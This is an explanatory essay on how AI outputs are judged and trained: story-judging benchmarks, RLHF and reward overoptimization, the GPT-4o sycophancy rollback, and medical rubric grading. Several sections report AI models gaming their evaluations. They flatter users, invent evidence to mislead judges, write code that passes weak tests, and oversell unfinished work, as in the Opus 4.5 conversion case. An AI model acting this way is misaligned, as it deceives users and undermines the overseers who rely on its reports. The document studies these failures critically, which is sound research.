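Suppose people compare each kept summary with one drawn at random from the same two, with a tie counting as half a win. Choosing blindly would score 50 percent. Choosing perfectly would score 75 percent, because half the time the random draw is the kept summary, which makes a tie. A model that picks the better summary 70 percent of the time scores 60 percent (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7). If choosing by its critiques finds the better summary only 60 percent of the time, the score is 55 percent. The GD gap is then 10 points, and the other two gaps are 5 points each.

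Saunders and colleagues found positive GD and GC gaps on every task except those the models could not do at all. A positive GD gap is easy to achieve, though, since any model that chooses better than chance will have one, however well or badly it writes.

The CD gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries it stayed roughly constant as models grew, so the models could apparently tell that some summaries were flawed without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the gap might also have arisen because the discriminator recognised the style of particular human writers in the training data and learned whose work tended to contain flaws.

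People found about 50 percent more flaws with the help of the models' critiques. These were 2022 models, and current ones may have quite different gaps. Saunders and colleagues also warned that critiques may be a poor training signal for subjective tasks, because when readers want different things, someone may find fault with any answer. Fiction is an obvious example.

### Predicting which story readers will vote for

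A test on fiction needs many verdicts, and *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes them from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Given two stories written for the same prompt, AI judges had to pick the one with more votes.

Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The winner also had to have been posted later, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. Longer stories still won 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed more pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training. A small model trained on pairs without the length correction reached only 70 percent accuracy and strongly preferred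 longer stories.

| Judge | Picked the more popular story |
|---|---|
| Small open models, no special training | 56–60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Best judges trained on Reddit votes | 78% |
| Trained judge that writes its reasons first | 72% |

Fein and colleagues concluded that written reasoning, which helps in mathematics and programming, adds noise when a model judges stories. The reasoning may also have been poor, because the trained judge learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which as a judge picked the more popular story only 70 percent of the time.

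Later evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning helps models judge writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, from poems to advertisements, after removing those with obvious errors. Ordinary reward models picked the text that human annotators preferred 52.7 percent of the time, and general-purpose models acting as judges 53.9 percent. Of three reward models that reason first, one reached 81.8 percent in English, the paper's headline result, while the other two scored 56.8 and 62.5 percent. Reasoning made no consistent difference among the general-purpose judges. *RMGAP* (2026) points the other way from the headline result, because models that generate text before judging did worse on writing than on reasoning tasks, while an ordinary reward model did slightly better.

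The near-chance scores in *Beyond Correctness* suggest that reward models rely heavily on errors when they judge writing, but two details call for caution. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so the pairs cannot have matched as closely in length as the paper implies. The paper also lists identical English scores for two different reward models in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

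A judge that does well on LitBench has learned to predict which stories Reddit users will vote for. Some of the prompts Fein and colleagues tried asked the model directly which story would get more votes. When they read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that the winners often had a twist or a clever joke. A quiet story with neither might do better in a literary magazine than on Reddit.

They also tried their best judge on new material. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt, and 46 people compared the two. People preferred the judge's pick for best 57 percent of the time and its pick for worst 41 percent. This small judge probably could not have written such stories itself, so its success is some evidence that recognising good writing is easier than producing it. But the margin is small for a comparison between the top and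 bottom of 64 stories.

AI judges can also favour AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most of 11 aspects of creativity, while an AI judge strongly preferred the AI stories. On some aspects, the judge gave every AI story the same score.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether training teaches models both to write predictable prose and to prefer it, using 1,389 stories from models at different stages of training. Later training made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed how much they preferred predictable stories as judges. A model's writing and its judgements can therefore change separately, and improving one may do little to improve the other.

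### Trained writers and general readers

The choice of human judge can reverse the result. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, mostly from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

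The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make the differences look larger than they are. A ratio of 1.87, for example, means that readers chose the AI passage 58 percent of the time, because it divides the odds of choosing AI (58 to 42) by the odds of choosing the human passage (42 to 58). Converting the other ratios in the same way gives these approximate figures:

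| Share of choices that favoured AI | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Match to the author's style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Match to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

Trained writers preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, but general readers preferred the AI writing, so the result depended on which group was asked. Once the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing.

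Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, looked at the reasons the same writers and 131 general readers gave for their judgements. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. The writers talked more about the narrator's point of view, what characters wanted and how particular images worked.

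*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) found a similar division in five earlier datasets covering 1,471 stories. One group of readers, mostly non-experts, cared most about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and the emotional tone changed. This could explain why some studies find that AI already writes better than people and others find that it doesn't.

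The writers agreed with each other more than general readers did. For the quality of prompted AI writing, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 among writers and 0.08 among general readers. But the writers had similar training, often in the same programmes, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared taste. Some may also have recognised which passages were AI-written. The more confidently a detection program identified a passage as AI-written, the less the writers liked it, and this relationship was much weaker among general readers. The program detected 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

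In interviews after the experiment, several writers were shaken to learn that they had preferred AI passages. One admitted to looking mainly for readability and worried about choosing the easier passage over the more original one. This suggests even expert judges can rely on surface qualities.

The preference for fine-tuned AI does not mean that it writes better fiction than people do. The task was to imitate another author in a short passage, and the fine-tuned models had been trained on that author's complete works, while the writers had 20 samples. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a plot holds together.

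### Forecasting the success of circus acts

Judges in fields other than writing show a similar mix of skill and blind spots. For *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016), the organisational researcher Justin Berg recruited 339 circus professionals (177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs) and 150 people from outside the industry. Each person watched ten videos of new circus acts and predicted what proportion of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the show. Berg compared these predictions with the reactions of 13,248 members of the public, who each rated one video and could give the performers part of a small cash bonus. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes the method.

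Creators predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, but overestimated how well their own would do. People who had both jobs fell in between. Managers did no better than outsiders, and did worse on one measure, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*.

The outsiders could not perform a circus act, but they forecast an act's success as well as the managers who choose acts for a living. This supports the view that recognising good work is easier than producing it. The creators' result complicates that view, because practice at producing seems to have made them better judges. Having once been a performer was not enough to give this advantage, since Lee (2016), in an account for Stanford's business school, reports that most of the managers were former creators. Managers tended to undervalue unusual acts, some of which were among the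 biggest successes.

Berg attributes this to creators spending time looking for new possibilities, while managers mostly compare ideas with what has worked before. He tested this by randomly assigning people to invent product ideas or to describe criteria for evaluating them. Both groups then ranked four other products, and the inventors more often put the best one first. However, the best product was also highly novel, so anything that made people favour novelty would have helped. The inventors might have done worse if the most novel product had been a failure. Comparing these two groups also doesn't show whether inventing helped or writing criteria hurt.

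### How to measure the advantage fairly

Berg could score his judges because he had chosen the audience as the standard. A test for fiction also needs a standard chosen before anyone sees the results. The people who set it must be different from the people whose judgement is being tested. If a reader's own verdict defines quality, she can never be wrong, and the test would always show that judging is easier than writing.

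Suppose an amateur called Nina reads pairs of published stories and, in 20 minutes, picks the one that a panel of general readers prefers 65 percent of the time. By the same calculation as for the summaries, her picks score 57.5 percent (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.65) against a story drawn at random from the same pair. She then spends two weeks writing her own story, which the panel prefers to a published one only 10 percent of the time. By this panel's standard, Nina can choose between two stories better than chance even when both are far better than any she could write.

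Suppose a panel of trained writers sets the standard instead, and Nina picks their favourite only 45 percent of the time. Her picks then score 47.5 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Her choices are the same as before, but she has lost her advantage as a judge because the readers who shared her taste no longer set the standard.

The test also needs an estimate of how well anyone could do. A second panel of similar readers could judge the same pairs, and its agreement with the first panel would give a realistic target. Individual readers would be a poor standard, especially general readers, who barely agreed with one another in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment.

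That experiment already contains some of the necessary data, because the same 28 people both wrote and judged. Researchers could check whether the better writers were also the better judges by comparing how often each writer's passages won with how often that writer picked the passages other readers preferred. With so few writers, this comparison could detect only a strong relationship.

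## Helpfulness: training AI on people's preferences

Developers can use votes like the ones readers cast on Reddit stories to change how a model writes. They depend on such votes to make chatbots helpful, because nobody has a rule for what counts as a helpful answer. People compare two answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

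### How votes become a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for a language model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of many requests. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred. The language model then answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far the language model drifted from the version that had imitated the contractors.

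Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted. During training they prioritized helping the user, but for the final evaluation OpenAI told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned a slightly different standard from the one OpenAI used to assess the result.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians published in 1952. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

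P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores mean that each answer has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A's score is higher by 1, it should win 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 percent. To go from votes to scores, we take the logarithm of the odds: ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

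Training improves the reward model's initially poor scores by reducing the average penalty across votes. The penalty for each vote is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the voter chose. Suppose 73 of 100 people choose A. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 for each vote for A and 1.31 for each vote for B, an average of 0.58. A difference of 3 points would make the predicted probability of A far too high and raise the average penalty to 0.86. The average is lowest when the difference is about 1, so training moves the scores there.

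### What a 73 percent preference can hide

Suppose A is a short answer and B is a long one. Perhaps everyone would prefer the short answer on reflection, but people vote in a hurry and each vote has a 27 percent chance of being a mistake. Or perhaps 73 percent of people always want short answers and the other 27 percent always want long ones.

If each person votes once, both situations produce 73 votes to 27, and the reward model learns the same score difference. Agreement between people is also the same, since two people chosen at random would agree 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²) in both cases. To tell the situations apart, we would have to ask the same person twice. Hurried voters would repeat their verdict only 61 percent of the time, while people with fixed tastes would always repeat it.

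Developers could reduce slips by making voting more careful, but this would not help the people who want long answers, because an assistant trained to maximise the score would keep giving them short ones. OpenAI acknowledged in its April 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users.

Rankings of three or more answers contain information that pairwise votes lack. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that identifying the different types of voter in a mixed group requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, if half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked the answers at random. But the divided group always ranks B second, while a random group would do so only a third of the time. InstructGPT's contractors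 ranked at least four answers at a time, but the training formula broke each ranking into pairs and so lost this information.

Group preferences can also run in a circle, which no set of scores can represent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts a tie for every pair.

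The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3 percent of the time. If chance agreement is 50 percent, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. A more recent benchmark, *HREF* (2024), collected four verdicts on each pair of answers and found 67 percent agreement overall, with a range of about 60 to 74 percent across 11 kinds of task. It compared each person with the rest of the group, so the lower figure doesn't show that people now agree less. An AI judge based on GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another.

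People may also agree on a wrong answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may favour confident answers even when they are wrong. If most of them do, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher.

### What happens as the score rises

A reward model can predict votes well on ordinary answers and still be a poor training target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how training against such a target goes wrong. Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the large model scored them.

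At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score levelled off and fell, while the proxy's kept rising.

One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the large model's score then follows a simple curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for this method is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

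| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in the large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these invented constants, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. The researchers worked out the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula.

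Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If its score were quality plus unrelated noise that followed a bell curve, picking higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, but by less than the increase in score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

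The "true" quality in this experiment was itself a model's score, so the curve shows what happens when a copy of a judge differs from that judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the judge's votes and what people want. They mention a robotic hand from earlier research that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even a perfect copy of those human judges would have rewarded this behavior.

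Larger proxies and more comparisons delay the fall, but the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, increasing the number from 1,000 to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 41 percent. The paper's experiments, which again used a model as the judge, fit the rule closely across 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is uncertain, but both fit far better than a gain that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons.

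Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Answers that convince without being correct

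Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as judges, which Gao and colleagues had not done. They chose tasks with known answers so they could see whether approval and correctness rose together.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

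The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

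| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

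After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on running tests, and faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so a lack of effort does not explain their additional mistakes.

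When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. But a flawed reward is not the only possible cause. In Leike's experiment with grade-school maths, solutions became harder to judge even though the model was rewarded only for correct answers.

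The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through only about a fifth of one in the three minutes allowed. More time would probably have reduced the evaluators' errors, but Wen and colleagues point out that people who vote on chatbot answers may spend only a minute on each. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in a commercial assistant.

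### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

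OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how signals are weighted can reverse which answer wins. Suppose a frank answer gets 2.0 from the main signal and 0 from users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer gets 1.5 and 1.0. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone. If the thumbs ratings count for 0.6 times as much as the main signal, the flattering answer wins by 2.1 to 2.0.

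OpenAI's automated tests generally showed good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

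The trial with users was a weak check on the training because both used much the same standard. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter, and it will then do well in a trial that counts thumbs-ups. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. The company is frank about its decision but gives no figures, and it calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

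### Overselling work that is hard to check

Flattery is fairly easy to notice once a model has millions of users, but other problems are less visible. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI agents often oversell their work, play down its faults and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks that no program can easily check. In his experience, models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well.

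In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert some software to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they tested the old code, and the model described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

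He suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult step succeeds half the time, and a grader gives 1 for success and 0 for a visible failure. Honest attempts score 0.5 on average. A model that skips the step and writes a confident summary scores 1 unless the grader notices. If the grader catches 30 percent of omissions, skipping scores 0.7 on average. A model that admits the omission scores 0. Training will therefore favour hiding the skipped step as long as the grader catches fewer than half of the omissions.

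Greenblatt found that having a second AI review the work helped. But reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, even when he had told them to look for the kind of cheating it concealed. Reviews also seemed to become less reliable when an agent used them repeatedly to guide its work, much as a proxy score does when it is optimised.

His evidence is mostly his own experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. He also runs agents unsupervised for long periods on unusually hard tasks, which he acknowledges makes the problem more common or more visible. But other reports are similar. For instance, the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats.

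In a long reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepted that the behaviour was more common than he had thought, but called current models "pretty aligned" in other respects. He argued that they seem to follow habits learned in training and do not plan to deceive anyone. In his view, they usually admit to a fault when asked, and they have not developed the hidden long-term goals that some researchers had feared by this stage. Greenblatt largely agreed, and had written that he did not think the models were pursuing coherent goals of their own. The two differ more about how reassuring this is. Users who don't know which question to ask will be misled whether or not the model intends to deceive them.

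Other replies, under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), questioned whether the problem is what models try to do or what they can do. A model may fail to mention a flaw because it didn't see it, but that is less plausible when it names the flaw as soon as someone asks, as happened with the software conversion. One reader compared the behaviour to employees getting promoted by looking competent, and thought it might be easier to correct in AI than in a human organisation. Another noted that Anthropic had just released Opus 4.7 and said it had improved on many of these behaviours.

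Companies have a commercial reason to fix such faults, since customers don't want unfinished software. Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree about what good work looks like. Customers may not notice the fault on those tasks, so companies will have less reason to correct it.

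### Which verdict should count

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks just after reading an answer. For some requests, such as a joke, nothing else matters.

With advice, the answer people prefer at first may not be the one they later wish they had read. Suppose Omar has three months' savings and asks whether to leave his job and open a café. One answer praises his courage, while another warns that the café may lose money for a year. He prefers the praise today, but if the café has closed by next spring, he will probably wish he had read the warning. OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o episode by saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

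Developers could also collect judgments made some time after the work is done. A reader commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* observed that much work is hard to check only at first. A strategy memo is easier to judge after six months, and an assistant could offer to check back in six weeks to ask what worked.

People who answer a follow-up question may not be typical of everyone who received the advice. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people benefit from a piece of advice, and 20 percent of them respond, while only 5 percent of the others do. The developer would get 120 good reports and 20 bad ones, and would calculate a success rate of 86 percent when the real rate is 60 percent. Luck also distorts later verdicts, since Omar's café might succeed against the odds and make a sensible warning look foolish. And if developers train on later verdicts, a model may learn to influence those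 too. Greenblatt warns that training on real use over long periods could teach models to pursue the appearance of success for longer, and even to tamper with the evidence people will use to judge them.

Most people probably use "help" to mean benefit, whether or not the user ever recognises it. Developers could estimate that benefit by giving two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen groups and comparing the groups' debts or health a year later. They would have to choose which outcomes to compare, and Omar might choose differently. He may care more about having tried to run a café than about his savings, and an assistant trained to protect his savings would then serve him badly. An assistant could ask him what he hopes to gain before it answers, so that a later judge could at least assess the advice against his own stated goal.

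## Medical answers graded by written criteria

A thumbs-up does not record what the user liked about an answer. Developers can instead write a rubric for each question, listing in advance what a good answer should contain, and have an AI model check answers against it. The rubric is meant to supply the missing test for a correct answer. Much of this work uses medical questions, where physicians agree on some of what an answer should include and a bad answer can do harm.

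### Verifier's law

In July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He added that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. His law depends on five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
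3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

People can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are writing an answer key for a mathematics competition and writing tests for a program. A rubric works similarly. Once a physician has decided what an answer about childhood fever should cover, an AI grader can quickly check thousands of answers against the list and rank them. The rubric does not make physicians agree, and the score tracks quality only as well as the list and the grader allow. Some medical questions also take years to answer, and a rubric cannot speed them up. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, another of Wei's examples, but testing it would take years.

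### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark of this kind, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it, according to *Introducing HealthBench*. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a weight, which is negative if it describes something an answer should not do. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the formula for the score:

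score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little under 0.4.

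GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, was 0.709. A grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77 percent of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. On *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with different criteria, an AI grader scored higher, at 0.84 measured against one group of physicians and 0.81 against another.

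As with grant reviewers, correcting for how harsh or lenient each physician is would do little to reduce disagreement, since this accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations might reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

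AI models have outscored physicians on HealthBench since its launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 both did so in 2025. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) tested physicians on a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, giving them unlimited time, web access and questions in their own specialty. A version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians still scored higher.

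These results do not show that the models would give better care. A physician's three sound sentences can score lower than a page of text that happens to meet ten criteria. Some recent scores are therefore adjusted for length. In June 2026, LLMReference's *HealthBench* listed three models with adjusted scores between 55.8 and 57.0 out of 100, which are not comparable with the unadjusted scores from 2025.

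### Full marks for dangerous advice

Suppose a mother writes that her two-year-old has had a temperature of 39°C since the morning and asks what to do. A physician writes five criteria, and three models answer.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | +6 | No | Yes | Yes |
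| Advises offering fluids often | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says paracetamol can ease discomfort | +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends antibiotics before a doctor has seen the child | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| Score | | 19/25 = 0.76 | 25/25 = 1.00 | 17/25 = 0.68 |

Answer B also tells the mother to try aspirin if the paracetamol does not work. Doctors advise against giving aspirin to feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare but sometimes fatal illness. No criterion mentions aspirin, so Answer B gets full marks and scores higher than the safer Answer A.

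The physician could add "recommends aspirin" at −10 points, which would cut Answer B's score to 0.60. But another answer might recommend ten times the right dose of paracetamol, and nobody can list every possible mistake. A general criterion such as "contains no dangerous advice" would cover them all, but the grader would have to know already that aspirin is dangerous in this case.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often real rubrics miss such faults. Another model inserted one error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, into each of a set of answers by o3. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80 percent of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On all three medical benchmarks in the study, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the altered one. With a tie counted as half a win,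 the original won only 60 percent of the time under HealthBench's rubrics. HealthBench Professional's rubrics did little better than chance, perhaps because they average about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although clinicians agreed that they could change treatment.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding a criterion for each type of error caught 91 percent of the invented evidence and 62 percent of the wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Searching for evidence on each claim caught about 78 percent of a set of errors the rubrics had missed. It also flagged something in 55 percent of the original answers, but nobody had checked those answers for mistakes, so some of the flags may have been correct.

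### Training on rubric scores

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubric scores as a training signal. Physicians can't write criteria for every training question, so a language model writes them from a reference answer. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

As with reward models, training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but here "high" usually means above the average for a group of answers to the same question. If Answers A, B and C formed a group, their average would be 0.81. Answer B scores 0.19 above that and Answer A 0.05 below, so this training step would make advice like Answer B's more likely, including the aspirin. This one case would matter little if most high-scoring answers avoided aspirin. Faults that tend to accompany high scores are more dangerous, such as the extra errors in an answer that covers everything.

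*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained small models on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three leading models check the grader's verdicts.

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the scores given by the three leading models had levelled off. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, implied something without stating it, or mentioned a related topic instead of making a specific claim.

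A stronger grader did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. When the leading models used the rubrics to compare medical answers from before and after training with that grader, they preferred the later answers 85.8 percent of the time. Without a rubric, the same models preferred the earlier answers 78.4 percent of the time. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

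The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out. The split is similar in HealthBench's physician-written criteria, at 76 and 23 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would help, and no physicians compared the answers. But AI judges are known to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is fairly convincing.

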